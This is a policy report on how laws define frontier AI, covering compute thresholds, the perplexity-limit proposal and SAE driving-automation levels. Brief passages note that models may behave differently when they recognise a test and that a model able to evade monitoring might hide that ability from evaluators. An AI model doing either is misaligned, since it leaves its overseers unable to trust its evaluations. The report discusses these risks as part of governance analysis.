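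The set of models called "frontier" changes quickly. The California report named eight as of March 2025. In May 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, named seven, none of which was on the earlier list. Both lists contain one model per company. In practice, people seem to use "frontier" for the best model from each leading developer, not for the top of a single ranking. A strict reading of the Bletchley definition would leave only one or two models.

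The table applies six of the definitions to three cases a regulator might face. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

| Definition | Last year's best model | Small specialised biology model | Open-weight model some months behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model, Bommasani and colleagues, 2021 | In | Unclear, since its data may not count as "broad" | In |
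| Frontier AI, Anderljung and colleagues | In if it could do severe harm | Out | In if it could do severe harm |
| Frontier AI, UK government | Out | Out | Out |
| Frontier AI model, Frontier Model Forum | In until a better model has been in wide use for a year | Out | In if it is less than about a year behind |
| Dual-use foundation model, US executive order | In if large and dangerous | Out, but had to be reported above the lower count of operations | In if large and dangerous |
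| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk, EU | In, unless it has fallen too far behind the best | Out | Depends on how far behind it is |

OpenAI's o3 was on California's list in 2025 but not on Sexton's in 2026. If o3 could help someone make a weapon in 2025, it can still do so, whatever OpenAI has released since. The Forum's 12-month rule delays a model's exit from the category, but the exit still doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is.

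There is a reasonable argument for removing older models from the frontier category. New models are worrying partly because nobody knows what they can do, and this uncertainty shrinks with use. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* therefore considers an "epistemic" definition, under which a model leaves the category once regulators understand it well enough. American chemical law similarly requires a licence for any substance not on the government's list of known chemicals. But someone must decide when a model is understood well enough, and a well-understood model can still be dangerous.

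The harm level *d* can also change. Sexton reports that Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their latest models because the models were skilled at cyberattack and defence, so that selected organisations could fix security flaws first. After the fixes, an equally skilled model would find less to attack, so ranking models against the current best makes more sense for cyber risk. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, because people cannot update their immune systems as quickly as their software.

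Most of the definitions exclude a small biology model because it is narrow, however well it performs. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that small models trained on the right data can match or beat much larger ones. When they compared two models at picking out objects in images, a specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 out of 100 for accuracy, and a general one with 3 billion parameters scored 73.4. This is good evidence that size is a poor guide to skill at a narrow task, but labelling images is very different from designing a pathogen.

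Anderljung and colleagues' reason for excluding narrow models is strongest when the developer intends harm. It is weaker when a company builds and publishes a model for designing medicines and a stranger uses it to design a toxin. The company could have foreseen this, but a law against making chemical weapons might not apply to it. Whether the exclusion is safe depends on whether legislators pass the more targeted laws.

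**An open-weight model some months behind.** DeepSeek's models appear on both lists, so policy writers treat open-weight models as frontier AI. A strict relative definition would exclude these models once they fell behind. Yet Anderljung and colleagues' worries about proliferation apply most strongly to open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have copied, and users can often remove the safeguards. A slightly weaker model that anyone can modify may be more dangerous than the best model behind a company's access controls. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" for work on the most advanced current models but warns that AI governance should also cover the models behind them.

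### Objections to the word, and replies

"Frontier" is also a metaphor. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) argues that land grabs and gold rushes in American history gave people a "permission structure for imperialism and exploitation", and that the idea of an AI frontier could do the same. Making Science Public compares the word to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, because it can suggest both pioneering work and danger ahead. Legislators have still used the word in laws that restrict AI companies, such as California's.

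Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that the term should be rejected altogether because it has associations with exploration and conquest and draws attention away from the harms AI does now and towards harms it might do later. An article in Scientific American accuses company laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Stilgoe similarly complained that the government had let the industry set the agenda for the Bletchley summit. He and others planned a fringe event for the day before, covering subjects such as policing, workers' rights and privacy.

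The charge that the risks are imaginary is weaker now than it was in 2023, when even Anderljung and colleagues believed that no released model had the dangerous capabilities they described. Companies now restrict access to their own models because of what those models can do to computer systems. The charge of distraction is harder to assess because it depends on whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other.

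Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should also urgently address the risks of current systems, and that frontier rules should be only one part of AI policy. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that separate laws on how people use AI systems cover discrimination and surveillance. California and Illinois have both frontier laws and laws on use. So the frontier debate has not prevented rules on present harms there, although those rules might have been stronger without it.

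Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Power and the Public Interest* that governments talked of a historic transformation, but their initiatives mostly produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and safety institutes with few powers. If they are right, the focus on future harms did little to address even those harms. Binding state laws have since answered part of this criticism.

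*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) analyses 31 texts on AI by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that the commentators' assumptions about the future left less room for democratic choice. It covers AI in general and does not measure the texts' effect on readers. But a definition of frontier AI based on what models "could" do raises a related problem, because legislators must rely on forecasts, and AI companies have the most information for making them.

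*Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to critics who think that looking ahead feeds hype. It defends speculation, but only about futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know of AI and society. The misuse of a somewhat better chatbot is probably one such future.

The more practical, legal reply is that a law that treats the most advanced models differently must define them, or companies will not know whether it applies to them. Some would then spend money on needless compliance, and others would break the law by accident. This is a good argument for having a definition, but not for the word "frontier". Biden's order instead used "dual-use foundation model", which conveys danger without suggesting exploration.

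### Where the definitions stand in 2026

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared seven documents that define these terms, including the Stanford paper, Biden's order, the EU's Act and a California bill. Four mention self-supervised training (in which a model learns from unlabelled data, for example by predicting missing words) and large amounts of data, but none specifies how much data counts as large. A company could use that gap to argue that a law does not apply to it. Some inconsistency is expected because the Stanford team was describing a field of research and had no reason to set a legal cut-off. Gupta and colleagues suggest "general purpose" might be a better legal term. It is more stable than "frontier", but it would cover many ordinary models that nobody considers a severe risk.

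American legislators have since settled on one wording. According to Maldonado, New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to adopt California's language, and an Illinois law and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives match it. These laws define a "frontier model" by training compute, so a model can qualify without being dangerous or among the best of its day. The EU still compares models with the most advanced ones.

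Definitions also differ outside the statutes. Sexton uses "frontier" to mean the state of the art at a given time. In November 2026, Ravindran and colleagues found no agreed definition. They sorted existing definitions by whether they rest on relative capability, on capability and risk, on training compute, or on a mixture, and added a group for people who consider the term hype. These differences matter in court because judges in many countries give undefined legal terms their ordinary meaning. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a judge's reading of "frontier AI" may therefore differ from an expert's.

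Maldonado and Sexton want a definition that changes as AI improves. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to base one on the capabilities relevant to severe harm. Anderljung and colleagues had a similar definition in mind in 2023, but did not solve the problem that testers can usually measure a model's capabilities only after training. Such a definition could therefore govern a model's release but would be hard to apply to its development.

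## Training-compute thresholds

Testers need a finished model, so legislators who wanted rules to apply earlier chose training compute, a figure they could know in advance.

### Why lawmakers chose a number of operations

Developers know roughly how many operations training a model will take before they start, because they must first fix the model's size, collect the data and reserve the chips. Officials can also check the figure against physical evidence. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that chips are physical goods, which makes them more "legible" to policymakers than software that anyone can copy. A number also leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities".

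Compute also used to be a good guide to capability. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published a paper on "scaling laws". They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Loss fell smoothly as compute rose, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the number of operations. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. Models with lower loss also tended to do better at other tasks, so a legislator in 2023 could reasonably assume that the models trained with the most compute were the most capable.

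### What the thresholds trigger

Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order that October set its threshold about five times higher, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. European legislators agreed on the AI Act two months later and chose a threshold of 10²⁵, which was low enough to include GPT-4.

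| Law | Threshold (operations) | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and the results of safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission, testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025 |
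| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | A public report with each new frontier model, and incident reports to the state. Companies with over $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California, with less time to report incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

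The EU's threshold is less final than the American ones. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can present evidence that it does not. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds. California has no such procedure for individual models.

### A worked example

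Consider a language model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to predict what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

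Here the total is 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and just below California's.

Small changes would move the model across a threshold. It would pass 10²⁶ if it were trained on 17 trillion tokens instead of 15, or if the developer used slightly more than 10²⁵ further operations on reinforcement learning, because California's total includes later training. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parameters are active for each token. If a tenth of the trillion were active, the total would be 9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold, although the company could still advertise a trillion parameters.

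Outsiders can make a rougher estimate by multiplying the number of chips by the top speed of each, the length of the run, and the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 90 days at 40% of top speed, perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Companies seldom publish all four figures, so outside estimates can be several times too high or too low.

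### How capability came apart from compute

In 2022 DeepMind showed the value of better training methods with two models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion. By the rule of thumb, they took about 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla still did clearly better on most tests, because DeepMind had used the computation to train a smaller model on more text.

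Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year. If that means each operation achieves five times as much as it did a year earlier, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using 2 × 10²⁵ after one year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The true rate is uncertain, but if efficiency only doubled each year, the developer would still get below 10²⁵ in under four years.

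Distilling a model from a stronger one also lowers the count. Training a 100-billion-parameter student model on five trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, however many its teacher took. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. California's definition has no such clause, and New York has since adopted California's wording.

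Reinforcement learning further weakened the link between training compute and capability. In 2024 OpenAI used it to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Ball argues that these were plainly at the frontier, but that many earlier thresholds would not have covered them. Counting reinforcement learning toward the compute total, as California does, only partly solves this problem, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one used for predicting text, and the law counts them equally.

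Finally, a model can do better if it uses more computation on each answer. In late 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quoted on Willison's AI blog, said that people now need to account for scaling both in training and in the compute used afterwards. The trillion-parameter model above needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁵ operations. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is 200 times as many but only about two billionths of the training total. Two customers could therefore get quite different abilities from the same model, even though its training compute is the same for both.

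It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from extra computation alone. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* guesses that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did better than brute force would have, but finds little evidence either way in the data OpenAI published.

The best evidence that training compute has become a weaker proxy for capability comes from Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

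*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, citing a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Vladimir Nesov, who replied in the thread, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks that several of them probably took fewer than 10²⁶.

SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a report on any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even one that was the best in the world when it came out. Anthropic probably still has duties under the law, because not all of its models are known to fall below that line, and Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than that. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ has held up better, because a model can use fewer than 10²⁶ operations and still be far above it.

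### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that training compute should be an easy first filter for finding the models worth examining. Officials would then use better evidence to decide what a developer must do. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a similar role for compute in 2023. Supporters of these thresholds don't usually claim that compute measures danger.

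A compute threshold used as a first filter resembles a medical screening test. The test may flag many healthy people, because a second test will clear them, but a sick person it misses gets no second test. Likewise, including a harmless model does little harm if the next step is a quick check. Leaving out a dangerous model is the serious mistake, and better algorithms make it more likely every year.

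The defence of compute thresholds as a filter is stronger for the EU, where officials can add models below the threshold or exempt models above it, than for California, where coverage depends only on the threshold.

One response is to lower the threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (October 2026) describes a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would classify models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and hurt startups. Sacks later said the leading models take roughly 10²⁷ operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

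Sacks and Kaplan can both be right if a few very large models take many times more computation than the rest. Models that advance the frontier would then use about as much computation as many ordinary ones, and no single threshold would separate them. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with over 10²⁵ operations. A revenue condition like California's would exempt most startups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

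### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball would have the law regulate companies rather than individual models. Developers already change their models almost weekly and may soon build models that learn continually, so it will be hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Ball also expects any fixed threshold to cover more and more models, including those of small firms that cannot afford to comply. Newsom had the opposite complaint, that dangerous models could fall below the threshold. Both can happen at once, as ordinary models use more training compute and strong ones need less.

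A company is easier to identify over time than a model. Rules for companies could also cover every model a developer builds, including those it uses only internally, along with its security and research practices. SB 53 already partly takes this approach. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, presented it as a requirement for "the largest AI companies" in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

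But someone still has to decide which companies to regulate. Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue test would have excluded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in 2025, before it had a product. Spending on AI research would be a better test for such a company, though accountants would have to agree on what to include. California's revenue test still depends on a compute threshold, since it applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that got excellent results from models trained with less compute would have no duties under that test, even if it earned billions.

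Ball's own proposal would make regulation voluntary, so nobody would have to decide which companies to regulate. Private bodies licensed by the government would inspect developers that opted in, and those developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. However, a careless developer could choose not to opt in.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still treats the choice of which companies to cover as open. California's government has since recommended that the state set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Taken literally, this would need no threshold. In practice, the state is unlikely to demand the same independent testing of a two-person startup as of OpenAI, so some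 kind of threshold would probably return.

### Testing capabilities directly

Testing what a model can do comes closer to what legislators care about than measuring its training compute. The Frontier Model Forum describes such a test for biological weapons, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, with and without access to the model. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

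Testing whether a model helps novices carry out an attack is expensive. Suppose that 20% of novices succeed alone and 35% succeed with the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 140 people in each group. They would have to repeat the study for later models and other kinds of attack.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for their role in governance plans. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Even with better tests, regulators would need a cheap way to choose which models to examine, so capability tests are more plausible as a second stage after a compute threshold than as a replacement for it.

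### The perplexity proposal

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, might make a better filter than compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that AI developers use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict or, equivalently, compress a very large body of data.

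To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and its perplexity would be 2. Predicting each token would then be as uncertain as predicting a coin toss. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. "Log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

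Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

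Unlike compute, perplexity measures a result of training rather than an input. Gopher and Chinchilla took similar amounts of compute, but Chinchilla's better training method gave it a lower loss. Developers can also measure perplexity during the main training run, so they could stop before they reached a limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator called Tenobrus, who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

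OpenAI's history shows the main weakness of training-compute thresholds. Compute is usually measured for pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and the measurement leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures from Kaplan's article. The capability score is from Anthropic's own index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
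|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both reasoning models, so ranking the models by loss does not match ranking them by score. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons are approximate because, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic did not test every model in the same way.

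Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could have released all of its early reasoning models without reaching it.

Progress in pretraining has since resumed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

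According to Radar Digital, other indicators of capability did not speed up as much. Researchers disagree about why. The acceleration might partly be a measurement artefact. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that this sort of problem could explain the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Kaplan makes three objections to perplexity as the basis for a limit:

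1. It leaves out what reinforcement learning adds.
2. Developers can change the figure by altering the training set-up or the format of the test.
3. A limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The third objection is the most serious because the limit itself could make AI less safe. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the figures in the table come partly from OpenAI's own models, and Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a difficulty. Pachocki also proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so the objections apply most strongly to a limit based on perplexity alone.

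Average loss per token is hard to compare between companies because each splits text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their average losses will be 0.77 and 0.56. An independent body could avoid this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

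A developer under a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never produces the letter "Z". The model would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick immediately, but a subtler one might be hard to tell from an honest change in training methods.

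Developers could keep improving their algorithms while a limit on training compute was in force, then use all the improvements at once when they lifted or broke it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well. They also think current models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the limit.

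Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think even a flawed limit would gain time and that developers could improve it. This seems right if the limit comes with a check on reinforcement learning. Without one, it could become another threshold that developers meet while capability grows in ways it doesn't measure.

Anthropic's alternative is to measure a finished model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new models. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry Kaplan and Pachocki, but they depend on the same imperfect tests of capability. A model that could evade monitoring might also be able to hide that ability from the evaluators.

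## The six levels of driving automation

Regulators of automated cars have mostly relied on a scale of levels rather than a measured quantity such as training compute. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Level 5 a computer can drive wherever a person could. SAE intended the scale, known as J3016, to be a shared vocabulary. Officials have since used it to decide which companies need permits, and some researchers have modelled scales for AI agents on it.

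### Where the levels came from

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-level scale of automation in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest level the human makes every decision. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the human.

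Their scale described a single decision, so a designer could pick a different level for each part of a job. Forty years later, Sheridan wrote that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020, *Unsafe At Any Level*). Sheridan cited the American government's levels for cars as a key example of levels that did not suit their context.

Two government bodies had applied the idea to driving by then. Germany's federal highway research institute, BASt, defined five categories, from "driver only" to "full automation", in a study of the legal consequences of automating cars. In 2013, when the study came out in English, America's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its own five levels, numbered 0 to 4. NHTSA's Level 4 covered any car that could complete a trip without human help, whether it could drive anywhere or only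 within one small district.

SAE's committee largely adopted the German categories and added a level at the top for cars that could drive without restrictions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) therefore had six levels, though it gave detailed definitions only for the top three. A summary in the trade magazine OEM Off-Highway, *Levels of driving automation are defined in new SAE International standard J3016*, listed "a step-wise progression through the levels" among the things the document offered.

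In 2016 the US Department of Transportation used SAE's levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles, and NHTSA dropped its own levels. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard. SAE revised the document in 2016, 2018, 2021 and 2026. It kept the six levels each time, but the text grew from 35 pages in 2018 to 52 in 2026. The SAE report *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* describes how the committee began with technical terms, then paid more attention to human roles, and later considered fleets of vehicles and the remote centres that assist them.

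### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

SAE starts from what it calls the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events and signalling, but not choosing the destination or the route. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the level of an automated feature depends on five questions:

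1. Does it control either steering or speed for a sustained period?
2. Does it control both at once?
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to what it detects?
4. Does it also handle the "fallback", which means getting the car to a safe state after a failure or when conditions no longer suit it?
5. Does it work only in certain conditions?

| Level, with its name until 2026 | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when something goes wrong | Conditions |
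|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | One each | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could manage |

The conditions in which a feature is designed to work are its "operational design domain". They can include the type of road, the speed, the weather, the time of day and the area. A feature must also work continuously to count as driving automation. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car can have it and still be at Level 0.

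The level describes the driving feature in use, and one car may have features at several levels. On a single trip, a driver could use Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway feature, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature that parks the car. With all of them off, the car is at Level 0. The term "a Level 4 car" is accurate only if a Level 4 system does all the driving, as in a robotaxi with no steering wheel.

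The most important boundary falls between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person in the driving seat is driving and has to watch the road constantly, even if the car is steering itself. At Level 3, the person may look away but must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4, the person is a passenger and can ignore such an alert, because the car will reach a safe state by itself.

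A Level 3 car may also be able to pull over by itself on some roads. In an interview published by SAE International (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave the example of a car that can stop on the hard shoulder but fails on a bridge without one. The car is at Level 3 because it cannot stop safely every time.

SAE states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and that they express the manufacturer's design intent, so no test can settle which level a feature belongs to. This has some odd results. A person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still counts as the user who is ready to take over. A Level 5 feature that encounters a road it can't handle does not automatically become Level 4. A Level 4 feature under test keeps its level even while a safety driver supervises it.

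### A ladder or a set of boxes

Since 2018 SAE has described its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal". The numbers are supposed to name different arrangements, not rank them by merit, technical sophistication or order of market arrival. SAE also forbids fractions such as Level 2.5, and in its 2021 edition it headed the definitions "Level or Category", presumably to make the levels seem less like a ranking.

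People still treat the levels as a ladder to climb. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found suppliers advertising "L2+" systems, a label that makes sense only if there is something between Level 2 and Level 3. Wendling replied to this, "There are no in-betweens!"

The levels are a poor guide to technical difficulty. SAE points out that airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, which they can do because they follow a fixed course behind barriers. A Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs much better technology. Level 3 may also be harder to make safe than Level 4 on the same road, because it relies on a person who has stopped paying attention to take over when needed. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, tested a highway feature on its own employees in 2013 and filmed them napping and using their phones. It gave up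 on handing control back to a person and worked on cars that would never need to.

The levels did not arrive in order. Waymo opened a Level 4 driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, some months before Honda leased the first cars with an approved Level 3 feature in Japan.

The number also conceals large differences within a level. A Phoenix robotaxi and an airport shuttle are both Level 4, but the robotaxi has to deal with cyclists and roadworks. SAE acknowledges that how the work is shared and the conditions of use are separate dimensions, which the scale "collapses" into one for simplicity. A proper description of a feature needs both the level and the operational design domain, but people usually quote only the level. In the table, Levels 4 and 5 have identical entries for who steers, who watches and who takes over. They differ only in conditions, so the principle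 of classification changes at the top of the scale, whereas Bowker and Star's ideal system would follow one principle throughout.

Still, SAE's claim that the levels are nominal goes too far. Swapping the numbers of Levels 1 and 4 would lose information, unlike swapping the numbers on Stevens's football shirts, because the system at each level does everything it did at the level below and one thing more. The levels are therefore ordinal in how much of the driving a system does or, between Levels 4 and 5, in where it can drive. They aren't ordinal in safety, difficulty or value to the public, so although Level 4 is more automated than Level 2, it isn't necessarily safer or more advanced.

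SAE contributed to the misreading by naming levels with words of quantity ("partial", "high", "full"). "Full", the name for Level 5, sounds like the goal. But John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, said in 2018 that Level 5 might never be achieved. A transport minister who waits for it before planning for automated cars could wait forever, even as robotaxis become common.

### What the critics object to

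The first well-known official warning about such scales came in 2012, before SAE's existed, when the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, told the American military to stop relying on levels of autonomy. The board had found that people took the levels for steps of increasing difficulty and assumed that a vehicle stays at one level, although the division of work between person and machine changes during a mission. SAE's later rule that a level applies to a feature, not a vehicle, deals with part of this complaint.

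Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe made a broader criticism of SAE's scale in 2020. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, the scale implies that automation increases in a straight line, that it directly replaces human work, and that more is better. The scale also gives little information about where cars will drive, which matters to a city government because it can make automation easier by changing the road. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, using simple technology, because nothing else can get onto the track. An official who thinks in SAE levels will probably focus on sensors and software and could overlook separate lanes, barriers or better road markings.

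Hopkins and Schwanen argue in *Talking about automated vehicles* (2021) that the levels have "intended and unintended performative effects", and that the experts and engineers who dominate the discussion have narrowed it. Research by Kim and colleagues modestly supports the claim about performative effects. They found that carmakers use the levels in internal meetings to set goals for new models, but switch to specific features once development begins. The scale therefore seems to influence the general goals for a car more than its design.

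Canellas and Haga, who had studied how people work with automation in aviation and the military, object to Level 2 in particular. They begin with the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in March 2018 while using its Autopilot feature. Tesla blamed Huang for not paying attention. Canellas and Haga reply that the accident was foreseeable, because Level 2 assigns people a job they do badly.

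Canellas and Haga argue that engineers designing Level 2 systems automate what they can and leave the rest to the driver. The driver's job is then mostly to watch for rare failures, and researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't do this for long. The driver has almost nothing to do until an emergency, then has to do everything at once, with no support from the car. Canellas and Haga compare this to a two-person assignment in which only your teammate gets the instructions. You have to finish the work without notice if your teammate fails, and you take all the blame if the team fails.

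This argument is convincing about supervised automation, but less so about the scale. Tesla decided what to automate, and drivers would have found Autopilot just as hard to supervise without SAE's scale, which only describes who is supposed to do what. More plausibly, the scale made the arrangement look like an ordinary stage of progress. It also gave the regulators who adopted it a definition that assigns the driver a job whether or not a person can do it. NHTSA did publish design guidance for Levels 2 and 3 in 2018, but Canellas and Haga think it avoided the basic question of whether people can do that job.

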